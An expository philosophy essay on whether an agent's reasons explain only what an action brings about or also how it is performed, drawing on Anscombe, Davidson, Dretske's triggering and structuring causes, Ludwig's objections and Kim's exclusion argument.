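# Whether an agent's goals explain how it acts or only what it brings about

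## Goals, actions and movements: the question

People usually explain what someone did by giving that person's reason for doing it. For example, she crossed the road because she wanted to catch the bus, or he whispered because he thought the baby was asleep. The philosophy of action studies such explanations. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether they are causal and how they fit with what biologists find out about nerves and muscles. A narrower question is how much they explain, since a person's goal may explain where she ended up without explaining how she got there.

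The American philosopher Fred Dretske used a very plain example. Clyde goes to the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes that there is one in the refrigerator. Few people would quarrel with that explanation, but it is harder to say what it explains, because a good deal happened when Clyde went to the kitchen. With a few details filled in, someone might ask why any of the following was so:

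- Clyde went to the kitchen and did not stay in the living room.
- He walked, though he could have run.
- He took the hall, though he could have gone through the dining room.
- He led with his left foot.
- Certain muscles in his legs contracted, in a certain order and with a certain force.

Wanting a beer clearly has something to do with his going to the kitchen. It seems to have nothing to do with his leading with the left foot, since he would have wanted the beer just as much had he led with the right. It is harder to say whether it has anything to do with the walking or the hall.

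Dretske tells a similar story about himself in the preface to *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which Lockery and Stich (1989) quote at length in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. He went to the kitchen for a drink, yet his body moved because muscles contracted in response to impulses from the central nervous system. If biologists can account for all the movements, biology may seem to settle why people do what they do. It is disputed whether the two kinds of explanation are even about the same thing. But the list about Clyde raises a difficulty that would remain even if nobody knew any biology.

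### Terms and two theses

| Term | Meaning | In Clyde's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state of affairs that an agent's behaviour aims to bring about | Clyde has a beer |
| Outcome | The result that the behaviour produces, leaving aside how it came about | Clyde is in the kitchen |
| Route | The particular sequence of movements or steps by which the agent reaches an outcome | Left foot first, at a walk, down the hall |
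| Full reason | A goal together with the agent's beliefs about its circumstances and the available means | He wants a beer and believes that there is one in the refrigerator |
| Reason explanation | An explanation of what an agent did that cites its goal, its beliefs or both | "He went because he wanted a beer" |
| Explanandum | The thing that an explanation is meant to explain | That Clyde went to the kitchen |

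The outcome of an action can differ from the agent's goal. If someone else has drunk the last beer, Clyde still ends up in the kitchen, and he still went there because he wanted one. The choice of starting goal also matters, because if the goal is to have a beer, being in the kitchen is only a step towards it.

A reason explanation need not state the full reason. Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, treats "He opened the refrigerator in order to get some beer" as the standard form. A speaker can convey much the same by citing what the man wanted or what he thought, and the listener infers the rest from context.

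The strong thesis is that an agent's reasons explain the outcome but nothing about how the agent acts to bring it about. The weak thesis is that reasons also explain some features of how the agent acts, but not others.

Whether an agent's reason explains how he acts depends largely on how much one counts as the reason. Clyde's desire for a beer, taken alone, would fit a trip to the shop or a knock on the neighbour's door as well as it fits a walk to the kitchen. His belief that there is beer in the refrigerator explains why he chose the kitchen. Lockery and Stich observe that if he had believed otherwise, he would have stayed where he was or looked somewhere else. If Clyde also believes that the dining-room floor is wet, that belief and his goal together explain part of his route, because they explain why he took the hall.

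So the strong thesis is fairly plausible about bare goals and much less plausible about full reasons. Its defender can reply that once Clyde has picked the hall for a reason, taking the hall has become a small goal of his own, and reaching the hall is an outcome. This reply works, but it makes the strong thesis true by definition, because "route" now covers only what the agent had no reason for. The weak thesis avoids this problem, but "some features" commits its defender to little until someone specifies which features.

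Neither thesis bears on whether a given reason explanation is true. "He went because he wanted a beer" may be true and still explain only a little of what Clyde did. It is false if he actually went to escape a tedious guest, even if wanting a beer would have explained well why he went through the hall.

### One event under many descriptions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that a list like the one about Clyde, which reads like a list of separate things, may contain several descriptions of one action. In one of her examples, a man may know that he is sawing a plank but not know that it is oak, that it belongs to Smith, or that the saw is squeaking. According to *Anscombe's Intention*, a page from the University of Notre Dame course God and the Good Life, sawing Smith's plank is not something he does in addition to sawing the plank in front of him.

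Whether an event was intentional therefore depends on how it is described. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally.

In Anscombe's best-known case, a man is pumping water. By moving his arm up and down he works the pump, which fills the tank that supplies a house, and because the water is poisoned, he is poisoning the people who live there. To find out under which of these descriptions his action is intentional, Anscombe uses the question "Why are you doing that?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply to anything the man is unaware he is doing.

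The same question, "Why?", puts the descriptions in order, from his movement to his goal. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, pumping to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the household. Each answer is a wider description of what he is already doing. The order can't be reversed, because the fact that he is moving his arm helps explain how he is poisoning the household, but not why.

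Further down the route, the man soon has no reasons to give. As he pumps, particular muscles in his arm and shoulder tighten and relax. If asked why he is contracting his brachialis, he will probably say that he didn't know he was. The question "why?", in Anscombe's sense, does not apply to the contraction, even though the contraction is part of the same episode as the pumping. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, by contrast, held that the man contracts his muscles intentionally under the description "doing something that causes the arm to move", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002). The two views differ less than they seem to, because even on Davidson's view the man has a reason to do whatever will move the arm, but no reason to use one muscle rather than another.

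We can also ask Clyde Anscombe's question. If we ask about his left foot, he will say that he hadn't noticed, and there is nothing more to ask. If we ask about the hall, he may say "to get to the kitchen". This shows that he took the hall intentionally and that his goal had a part in it, but it does not explain why he took the hall when the dining room would have served. If pressed, he may say "no reason", which, as Davidson remarked about such answers, usually means that there was no further reason. A feature of the route can therefore be intentional even though the goal does not explain why the agent chose it over the alternatives.

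The descriptions of the pumping form a single chain in which each serves the next, but an action's descriptions need not be related this way. In *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, a man's walk is both a visit to a friend and an errand to post his wife's letter. Each description has its own reason, and neither is a means to the other. They are still connected, because his wife would not have asked him to post the letter if he had not been going out to see his friend. Someone who knew only about the letter could truly explain the errand but would not know why he was going out in the first place.

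Anscombe saw that if the pumping and the poisoning are one action, it is hard to say when the man poisons the household, since his arm may come to rest hours before anyone drinks. Philosophers still disagree about where an action begins and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some who identify it with the visible movement of the body, some who include the whole process up to the final effect, and some who identify it with the trying that starts the process. The choice affects what counts as a feature of the action. If Clyde's action was only his trying to go, his passage down the hall was a consequence of the action, but if it was the whole process, the passage was part of it.

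### Davidson: the reason as a cause

Anscombe's question picks out the descriptions under which someone acted for a reason. But people often have several reasons for the same action and act on only one of them. Davidson took up that problem in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Like Anscombe, Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler.

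Davidson calls the reason in such a case a primary reason, and it consists of a pro-attitude and a belief. A pro-attitude is any attitude in favour of something, such as a desire, a sense of duty, a taste for loud company or a passing urge. The agent need not judge the thing worth doing. Davidson says a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea. For a pro-attitude and a belief to be the primary reason for an action under some description, the agent must favour actions that have a certain property and believe that this action, so described, has it. The man who flips the switch favours actions that turn on the light, and he believes that flipping the switch is one.

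That condition is necessary, but Davidson argues that it is not sufficient. Someone may exercise, want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, yet exercise for some other reason, perhaps because his doctor frightened him. Davidson proposes that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight, and did not just exercise *and* want to lose weight, only if the primary reason caused the action.

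Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it, and that no cause was needed. When a driver's arm goes up, we understand why once we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but pointed out that this leaves open whether reasons also cause actions. Calling an injury a burn, for example, redescribes it by its cause. The driver might also have had a reason to signal and raised his arm, yet not have raised it for that reason.

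This argument rests partly on the lack of a better account, as Davidson acknowledged, so a plausible rival would weaken it. George Wilson and Carl Ginet, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, hold that an agent's intention in acting can explain the action without being cited as its cause. Wilson appeals to the objective at which the agent directed the act. Michael Thompson starts from explanations such as "I am breaking an egg because I'm making an omelette", in which a larger action explains one of its own steps. Davidson's view remains more widely held, although he conceded that the desire must cause the action in the right way, since a desire can bring about the thing desired by a fluke (a "deviant causal chain").

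Suppose Davidson is right that Clyde's desire for a beer, together with his belief about the refrigerator, caused his walk. His reason then caused a particular event, a walk that happened to begin with his left foot. Does the reason also explain why the walk began with that foot?

The causal claim does not settle the question. For Davidson, causation relates events however they are described. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13. But the hurricane does not explain why the catastrophe was reported on page 13. Explanation, unlike causation, depends on how events are described, so a reason may cause an event but explain it under only a few of the descriptions that fit it.

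Davidson himself noticed that a want is less specific than the action that satisfies it. When someone turns on a light, he does it at a precise moment and in a particular way, and "every detail is fixed". He did not want those details in particular, and any of an indefinitely large number of actions would have satisfied his want equally well.

Meeting the two-part condition on primary reasons does not ensure that an agent's goal explains how he moves, either. Suppose Clyde pays attention to his feet, favours actions that will get him a beer, and believes that this walk to the kitchen, left foot first, will get him one. His reason meets the condition under a description that mentions the left foot, but it does not explain why he led with that foot, since he would have got the beer just as surely by leading with the right.

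A want can even cause every step of a route without there being a reason for each. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Alston quotes, argued that a single desire to take ten steps may cause all ten, with no separate desire before each one. Alston adds that when we ask why a house burned down, we normally want to know how the fire started, and we accept the answer as an explanation of the whole event. It would be odd to expect that answer to explain the order in which the rooms caught fire. If Clyde's reason explains his walk in the same way, the strong thesis has some support.

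The timing of actions suggests the opposite. Davidson's driver can often say that he raised his arm *when* he did because he had just noticed his turn coming up. When he moves is a feature of the route, and here something he perceived explains it. Davidson allows that in other cases people act intentionally but cannot explain at all why they acted just then. We would expect this mixture if the weak thesis were true.

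Davidson's causal claim is compatible with either thesis. To choose between them, one needs to know which feature of a want or belief explains behaviour, and under which descriptions of the behaviour it does so. According to *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), Dretske started from the same claim but gave reasons a different causal role, as structuring causes, which explain why an event inside the agent produces the movement it does.

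## Dretske: how reasons explain behaviour

Suppose that Clyde's belief that there is beer in the refrigerator is a state of his brain. That state has a meaning as well as electrical and chemical properties, but perhaps only the electrical and chemical properties matter when it sets his legs in motion. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's comparison for this worry. A soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken even if the words she sang had meant nothing.

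In *Explaining Behavior* Dretske tried to show that what a belief means helps to explain what the believer does, whereas the meaning of the soprano's words does not help to explain their effect. In his 1989 paper "Reasons and Causes", he wrote that if beliefs and desires made no causal difference to behaviour, he could not see why they would be worth having.

### Behaviour as a process

Dretske begins with what needs explaining. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of his arm going up when he turned on his computer. He could not have raised his arm without its rising, but it could have risen without his raising it, for instance if someone else had lifted it. Someone who asks why the arm rose wants the cause of an event, whereas someone who asks why Ludwig raised it is, on Dretske's view, asking about a process.

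Dretske reserves the word "behaviour" for the whole process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M, and he treats the movement as the product of that process. If a passenger pushes Bonnie's arm while she is driving, her arm moves, but the movement is not part of her behaviour because its main cause is outside her. If she turns the wheel to avoid a child, a state inside her causes her arm to move, and her behaviour is the process of that state causing the movement.

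The process may continue outside the body. When someone lifts a cup, C causes the arm to move and the arm causes the cup to rise, and all of this is part of lifting the cup. So the product of behaviour can be a result outside the body as well as a bodily movement.

### Triggering and structuring causes

To explain behaviour, then, is to explain why C caused M. Dretske held that this question can have two quite different answers, and he used a thermostat to distinguish them. The thermostat turns on a heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. If the heater has just come on, one good explanation is that the room got colder, which changed the state of the thermostat and made it switch on the heater. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that set off the process at that moment.

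A visitor could know all this and still wonder why the cold turns on the heater and not the washing machine. The answer is that someone connected the thermostat to the heater. That act is the structuring cause. An encyclopedia entry, *Dretske, Fred (1932–)*, quotes the book's definition of it as "the processes which explain why C causes M".

Lockery and Stich give an odder example, in which a thermostat controls a garage door. On a warm day, guests see the door suddenly open. An engineer could trace every step from the bending of a metal strip to the turning of the motor, but the guests would still want to know why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner found that an open door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.

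An event is a triggering or a structuring cause only relative to some effect. The electrician's work is a structuring cause of the heater's coming on tonight, but the triggering cause of the thermostat's being connected. Ludwig notes that Dretske made this clearer in "Mental Events as Structuring Causes of Behavior" (1993) than he had in the book. "Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior" (Dretske, 2004) uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. These structuring causes are still present when the cursor moves, whereas the electrician may have left the house years before the heater comes on.

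Dretske applied the same distinction to people. Suppose a duke stands up because the queen has entered the room. Her entry is the triggering cause. It makes him believe that she is entering, and that belief makes him stand. But one can also ask for the structuring cause, which explains why the belief makes him stand rather than wave or do nothing. According to Dretske, when we ask for an agent's reasons we are "always looking for a structuring cause".

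*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that the thermostat and the duke have little in common. It draws on Dutch, which has several words for "because". *Doordat* fits the thermostat and *aangezien* fits the duke, and speakers cannot swap them, since *aangezien* suggests someone who considers what to do. This is good evidence that Dutch speakers distinguish between devices and agents, but weaker evidence that reasons are not causes, because a language may well have a special word for one kind of cause.

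### How an inner state comes to mean something

An electrician uses the metal strip in a thermostat to switch a heater because the strip bends as the temperature changes, so its shape carries information about the temperature. But the electrician already has beliefs and desires, so the thermostat doesn't help explain what beliefs and desires are. Dretske needed a case in which an internal state acquires a function because of the information it carries, without anyone wiring it up, and he found one in learning.

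Dretske's basic notion is indication. In a tree trunk, an unusually wide fifth ring indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. If the tree stood in a dry place, the ring may also indicate that a lot of rain fell that year. Lockery and Stich treat indication as strong correlation. Ludwig gives a stricter definition, which Dretske adopted in reply to critics: C indicates F if the probability of F, given C and certain fixed background conditions, is 1. On this definition nothing can indicate falsely, so a ring that is wide for some reason unconnected with growth does not indicate vigorous growth.

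Beliefs can be false, so a belief must be more than an indicator. Dretske allows for error by saying that a state *represents* F when it has the *function* of indicating F, since a thing can fail to perform its function. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, illustrates this with his cat, Zoey. As a kitten, she sometimes went to her dish after hearing food fall into it, and found food there. In time, the internal state that accompanied the sound began to make her run to the dish. If the sound of marbles triggers the same state, she runs there but finds no food. The state has the function of indicating that food is being poured, so in this case it represents food being poured when none is.

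A state gets such a function by what Dretske calls recruitment. C comes to represent F when C comes to cause M *because* C indicates F. If a blow to the head had connected the same state to Zoey's legs instead, the state would make her run just as fast, but that connection would not make it represent anything.

Recruitment also requires a result that rewards the animal. Food rewards a hungry cat but does little for one that has just eaten. Dretske calls the rewarding result R and identifies a "pure desire" for R with the animal's tendency to form a link between C and M when M brings about R. In this basic sense, an animal wants food when getting food would strengthen whatever link led to it.

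The desire still matters after learning, because C causes M only if the right motivation is present. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* gives the example of a trained rat that sees the bar but presses it only when hungry. The belief and the desire together determine what the animal does, so a reason in Dretske's account is closer to a full reason than to a bare goal.

### The rat and the lever

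Dretske's model case is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal can get food by pressing a lever. The rat gets food only if it presses the lever while a light is on.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the rat's case |
|---|---|---|
| F | A condition in the environment | The light is on |
| C | An internal state that indicates F | A perceptual state that goes with the light |
| M | What C comes to cause | Pressing the lever |
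| R | The result that rewards M | Food |
| D | The desire for R | The condition, such as hunger, in which food is rewarding |

At first, the light produces C in the rat, and probably many other states that indicate the light equally well, but none of them makes the rat press the lever. Eventually the rat presses it by chance while the light is on and gets food. As this happens again, C gradually begins to cause the pressing movement, so the rat starts to press when the light comes on. Pressing in the dark brings no food, so states that go with darkness do not begin to cause the movement.

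A biologist can trace how the rat came to press the lever, from the light, which was the triggering cause, through the retina to the paw. But to explain why C causes pressing, rather than scratching or running, we have to mention that C indicates the light, because pressing in the light brought the hungry rat food. If the food had depended on a tone instead, some state that indicated the tone would have gained control of the lever-pressing.

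The same process gives C the function of indicating the light, and the rat then has at least a simple belief, a "proto-belief", that the light is on. Finding out whether a trained rat presses for the food or merely out of habit requires a different experiment.

Lockery and Stich point out that even a complete account of the steps from stimulus to movement would not explain why one rat presses when the light goes on and its identical twin does not. To explain the difference, we need to know what happened to each rat in the past.

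Nervous systems seem to contain links of the kind Dretske needs. Lockery and Stich describe research on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that draws in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. A shock to the tail makes it draw in the gill much more strongly. When experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill's response to that neuron grew, but its response to an unpaired siphon neuron did not. The change took place at the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. The connection already existed and learning just strengthened it, but Dretske needs only that the link to one particular neuron grew stronger because of what that neuron indicated.

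### What the account implies about routes

The view that reasons explain outcomes and not routes is an interpretation of Dretske's account. It does not follow from his definitions, and some of his wording suggests that reasons explain routes too. In the preface to the book, he wrote that however well biologists come to explain the movements of his limbs, "I remain the expert on what makes me move the way I do". The way someone moves seems to include more than where he ends up. Elsewhere in the book, Dretske asks why a representation has one effect "rather than some other effect", without saying how finely we should describe the effects. His 2004 paper claims that facts about representation can be structuring causes of behaviour, but it does not separate outcome from route in that claim either.

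So what learning explains depends largely on what M is. M is by definition a bodily movement, and if we take this literally, learning explains why one type of movement occurs rather than another. The sea slug fits this reading well. The shock by itself makes the gill withdraw, so the reinforcer determines which movement the animal learns.

In the Skinner box, food depends on the lever going down, and the rat can press it with either paw or its nose. Stich, writing alone, gives M as "bar pressing behavior", which covers all three movements. On this reading, M is a type of result. Dretske's scheme allows this, since behaviour can extend beyond the body. Learning would then explain why the lever goes down when the light is on, but not which paw the rat uses.

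The strong thesis is not simply right on the second reading and wrong on the first, because a structuring cause can explain more than the agent's reason does. A rat might always use its right paw because its first successful press happened to be with that paw, the food strengthened the connection, and the rat never tried the left. This history explains why it uses the right paw, but its reason does not, since a hungry rat that believes the light is on has just as much reason to use the left. So even if every reason explanation cites a structuring cause, as Dretske holds, it may cite only part of one.

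Now suppose the experimenter gives food only for presses with the left paw. A rat that masters this task uses its left paw because doing so has brought it food, so its desire for food now helps to explain a feature of the route. This suggests making the weak thesis more definite by saying that a reason explains the features of behaviour that the reward depended on during learning. Dretske does not put it like this, but it follows naturally from his account of recruitment. It also allows for intermediate cases. If one paw is less tiring to use, the comfort may itself be a small reward, which would explain the choice of that paw in the same way.

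What C indicates can also help explain the direction of a movement. Richardson describes neurons in the owl's brain that fire only when a sound comes from one region of space. They send signals to an area that helps turn the owl's head towards the sound. If learning gave such a neuron control of the turn because of what it indicated, its content would explain why the head turned to that side, but not which fibres in the neck produced the turn.

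On Dretske's account, an agent's reasons don't explain the timing of an action. The duke stood up when he did because the queen came in, and for Dretske her entry is a triggering cause. The duke's reasons explain only why her entry has that effect on him. Similarly, Davidson's driver signalled when he did because he noticed his turn, and his reason explains why noticing a turn makes him signal. In ordinary speech we are less strict. "He stood up because he saw the queen come in" cites something the duke believed, and it explains the timing quite well. Dretske leaves the timing out only because he uses "reason explanation" more narrowly than most people do.

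The force and path of the rat's paw vary slightly from press to press. The training ended before any of these presses, so it cannot by itself explain why Tuesday's press differed from Monday's. To explain such differences, we need the triggering causes, the state of the rat's muscles and how the rat was standing.

This also opens the account to an objection. Dretske explains why states of one type cause movements of another type, but we may want to know whether the meaning of C made any difference to one particular press. During that press, the paw responded to electrical signals, and it would have responded the same way whatever they meant, just as the soprano's singing would have broken the glass whatever her words meant.

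Dretske can answer that the rat's behaviour on Tuesday was C's causing M, and that C would not have caused M without a history in which C indicated the light. This makes the meaning relevant to Tuesday's press, but only indirectly. To give meaning a more direct role, one could treat beliefs as Dretske treats behaviour. Just as pressing a lever is more than the movement of a paw, a belief might be more than the brain event that sets the paw moving.

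### One belief, many kinds of behaviour

The rat has one response to the light, but a person can respond to the same belief in many ways, and Ludwig bases one of his main objections on this difference. Suppose he believes that you have insulted him. If he is timid, he may do nothing. If he is quick to anger, he may insult you back, hit you, or start planning your downfall. Next week, in another mood, he may respond to the same belief differently. His response depends on his other beliefs and desires, and on his habits and attitudes, and no list of the possible responses would be complete.

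In Dretske's account, the meaning of an internal state C helps to explain why C causes a movement M, because C acquired that meaning while it was coming to cause M. If C later causes a different movement, this history does not seem to explain why. So the account would leave out most of what a belief can explain.

Ludwig adds that he does not mean the many ways of doing one thing, such as tying one's shoes. His objection therefore differs from the question about the rat's paws, and a defender cannot meet it by describing M more broadly. "Lever down" covers presses with either paw, but no useful description covers hitting someone, plotting against him and keeping quiet. Describing all of these as "whatever the belief causes" would not help, because learning cannot recruit a state to produce behaviour defined only as the belief's effect.

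A related difficulty concerns meaning. If we know only that C represents the light, we can infer from Dretske's definition that C came to control some movement because it indicated the light, but we can't infer which movement. Dretske could build the movement into the meaning, so that C would mean one thing in a rat that had learned to press and another in a rat that had learned to run to the food tray. But surely both rats could believe simply that the light was on.

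Ludwig considers a better reply on Dretske's behalf. Perhaps learning gives C a role in which its effects depend on which other states are present, rather than the job of causing one movement. The hungry rat is a simple example, since C makes it press only when it wants food.

Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could produce such a role on the scale that people need. Reward strengthens links between an animal's internal states and its behaviour, and it is sensitive only to stimuli that reach the animal's body. But the new role would have to depend on what each belief is about, which may be far away, and it is unclear how reward could be sensitive to that. The rat's hunger shows that one state can modify the effect of another, but that case is much simpler than a person who takes offence and waits for the right moment to act.

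Andrew Melnyk raised a similar complaint about novel behaviour. People constantly have reasons for doing things that they have never done before and that nobody has ever rewarded. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted that he had not extended his account to such cases but rejected the claim that it could not cover them, and he noted that chapter 6 of his book was about this issue.

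It matters a lot whether the extension works, because most routes are partly new. If someone has left a ladder in the hall, Clyde will go round it, though he may never have gone round a ladder on the way to a beer before. He has a good reason for the detour, but if reasons explained only the connections that past rewards had set up, they would not explain it. To include the detour, the account has to allow states that got their meanings on earlier occasions to combine to produce a new movement. But then the way those meanings fit together explains the movement, and the rat's training is no longer a model for that explanation.

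Hilbert, in *Content, intention, and explanation*, grants Dretske's account of single pieces of behaviour and asks about long sequences of them. A sequence can be coherent because each part helps to bring about a goal, or because some parts make sense only if we suppose that the agent will reach the goal. For instance, someone who is going to the seaside next week may buy a train ticket, which helps to get her there. She may also pack a swimming costume, which doesn't help her get there but would be pointless to pack unless she was going.

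Hilbert describes chaining, a simple way for a sequence of actions to be coherent. A rat might learn to climb a ladder to a platform, to pull a chain once on the platform, and to press a lever once the chain has opened a door. Each step puts the rat in the situation that triggers the next. The sequence leads to food because the rat's learned responses fit the layout of the cage, and the rat need not represent the whole route. Dretske's account handles chaining well because it can explain each step separately.

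But not every coherent sequence is a chain. Packing a swimming costume is not a response to being at the seaside, because the traveller is still at home. Hilbert argues that the account has trouble with important features of extended sequences even if it is right about individual behaviours. This matters for routes, which are often long sequences. If each step has its own learned connection, we can explain every step and still not know why the agent took these steps together and in this order. We would ordinarily explain that by citing a plan, but such an explanation relies on a representation of something that has not happened yet, and nothing in the rat's training corresponds to that.

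### Whether the meaning comes too late

Ludwig's most serious objection is that C comes to represent the light too late for this to explain why C came to cause lever-pressing. C gets the function of indicating the light, and so represents it, only when C takes control of pressing, and by then C already causes pressing. The explanation is instead that C indicated the light during training, when, on Dretske's definitions, C was not yet a belief.

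Dretske heard an earlier version of Ludwig's paper at a conference in 1991 and replied that the meaning of a belief may not itself be a cause, but that knowing the meaning tells us about one. When we learn that C represents the light, he argued, we learn that C must have indicated the light in the past, and that past fact played a causal part. Ludwig asks why, if this is all that meanings do, we don't simply cite the past fact. He also thinks the reply gives up the main aim of the project, which was to show that reasons themselves are causally relevant.

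The pointer reply seems to me adequate for ordinary purposes only if meanings are easier to know than histories.

We can often tell what someone believes by asking him, without knowing how he came to believe it. This helps make reason explanations useful, but Dretske wanted to show more than their usefulness.

Ludwig also puts the objection as a formal argument. Take the claim that C causes pressing because C represents the light, and replace "represents" with Dretske's definition of it. The result is roughly:

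*C causes pressing because (C causes some movement because C indicated the light).*

The part in brackets is itself an explanation, so the sentence offers the fact that one thing explains another as the explanation of C's effect. Ludwig then adds a premise. Whatever explains why C causes pressing must also explain why C causes some movement, since pressing is a movement. It follows that:

*C causes some movement because (C causes some movement because C indicated the light).*

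Ludwig calls this nonsense. If the fact that C indicates the light explains why C causes some movement, then that fact alone is the explanation, not the further fact that it explains something.

The added premise is open to doubt. Suppose a woman wore her red coat because she likes red. Wearing a red coat entails wearing a coat, but she wore a coat because it was cold, not because she likes red. An explanation of a specific fact need not explain a more general fact that follows from it. The formal argument is therefore weaker than it looks, but the objection about timing does not depend on it.

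Richardson discusses the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's charge that the theory is circular. He accepts this charge against the theory as it stands, and he amends the theory with the notion of a "standby function", which he says leaves it substantially the same. Such an amendment would also meet Ludwig's objection only if it gave C its function before C takes control of the movement.

The explanation may not even need the past fact that C indicated the light. Indication is a general relation, meaning that, given the background conditions, the light is on whenever C occurs. But the rat's brain changed because of particular occasions on which C occurred, the light was on, the rat pressed and food arrived. If C and the light had coincided on those occasions by luck, the same link would have formed. One could conclude that the coincidences were the real structuring cause, and that neither meaning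 nor information played a role. Dretske could reply that the general relation explains why the coincidences kept happening, which is plausible for a long course of training but less so for a short one.

### What the state means, and whether it needs a history

Lockery and Stich raise a different objection, that C indicates too many things. Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies are harmless but look like monarchs, so the bird avoids them too. The state in the bird that now causes avoidance indicates noxious monarchs, monarchs in general, and the larger group of monarchs and viceroys. The problem is to determine which of these it represents.

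Dretske's rule is that a state C represents the condition whose indication explains why C came to cause a movement M. Lockery and Stich say that for the bird, this condition would be noxious monarchs. But they show that the rule gives an odd result for a rat that gets food for only some of its presses in the light. The rat's state would represent only the flashes on which pressing produced food, although the rat cannot tell these from the others and keeps pressing at all of them. If we say instead that C represents everything that sets it off, C can never be mistaken, and the bird has no false beliefs about viceroys. Richardson thinks that a more careful analysis of "function" solves the puzzle. Until the puzzle is solved, it is uncertain which reason we are giving when we explain the bird's behaviour by its beliefs.

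Some beliefs are about things that nothing could ever have indicated. Young (2012), in *Grounding Mental Content*, mentions a child who wonders what Santa Claus will give her. Such thoughts can guide action as well as any others. Yet no state of the child has ever indicated Santa Claus, so none can have gained control of her movements by indicating him. Dretske's defenders might say that she built the thought from simpler ones about men, beards and presents, which do derive from indication. Young herself concludes that meaning cannot arise from causal structures at all.

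Ludwig also has a simpler reason to doubt that we are asking about the past when we ask for someone's reasons. If you became convinced that a man had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still be willing to say that he opened the window because he wanted fresh air. On Dretske's account you would be wrong, because learning could not have given his inner states their functions.

Dretske's defenders can reply that such a man would have no beliefs or desires, however much he behaved as if he had. Ludwig expects this reply, and thinks the ease with which we imagine the case is itself some evidence against the theory. He notes that the length of time does not matter. The man could be thirty years old, as long as his dispositions did not come from the kind of learning Dretske describes. Ludwig does not rest his case on this intuition, and it probably could not support his case alone, since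 people who accept Dretske's theory will not share it.

Dretske's computer example suggests another solution. A computer assembled five minutes ago moves its cursor when the mouse moves, and its hardware and programming explain why, whatever their history. Likewise, the present wiring of the five-minute-old man's nervous system explains why one of his inner states makes him open the window. But this wiring is a physiological fact, and on Dretske's theory it has no meaning without a history. Ludwig, crediting the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, concludes more broadly that physiology can supply structuring causes as readily as triggering ones, so the distinction between them does not by itself give reasons a role in explaining behaviour.

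## Whether reasons and physiology explain different things

If physiology can supply structuring causes as well as triggering ones, that revives an older worry about reasons. If physiologists could explain both every movement Clyde makes on his way to the kitchen and how his nerves came to be connected as they are, his reasons might have nothing left to explain.

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) argued that the laws of a finished physiology would have the form "whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain state, it makes a certain movement." With such laws and enough facts about a man's nervous system, a scientist could deduce, without referring to his purpose, that he will walk across a room. Malcolm concluded that if an action can be explained this way, it cannot also be explained by the agent's purposes.

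Jaegwon Kim returned to the question in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1989), using the example of someone climbing a ladder, and gave a milder answer than Malcolm's. According to the abstract of the Spanish version, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (Kim, 1990), the same behaviour can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation, but no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. So if physiology completely explains the climb, the climber's reasons can explain it only in a way that depends on the physiology.

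### The exclusion argument

Kim's principle is one premise of what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Vicente (2002), in *The Dual Explanandum Strategy*, sets the argument out with three premises:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental events produce changes in the physical world.
3. One event does not have two causes, or causal explanations, that are each complete and independent of the other, except in cases of overdetermination.

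If Clyde's wanting a beer moves his legs, and events in his nervous system are already sufficient to move them, then the want can't be a further, independent cause. The usual conclusion is that mental events are physical events. A philosopher who rejects that conclusion, but accepts that the events in the nervous system are sufficient and that the movement has no further, independent cause, has to say that Clyde's wanting a beer did nothing to move him, a view called epiphenomenalism.

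The main support for the first premise is the record of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) reports the argument that physicists have found the causes of many kinds of physical event without needing a separate mental cause, and are unlikely to need one to fill the remaining gaps. The first premise does not rule out mental causes by itself, because an event with a sufficient physical cause might also have a mental one.

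The third premise rules out that possibility. Overdetermination does happen, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if every action had two independent causes. It would also suggest that Clyde's wanting a beer would have moved his legs even if the events in his nervous system had not occurred, which is hard to believe. The blog post *quote of day* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Kim says that a belief and a desire must "work through" the chain of physical causes that ends in a muscle contraction.

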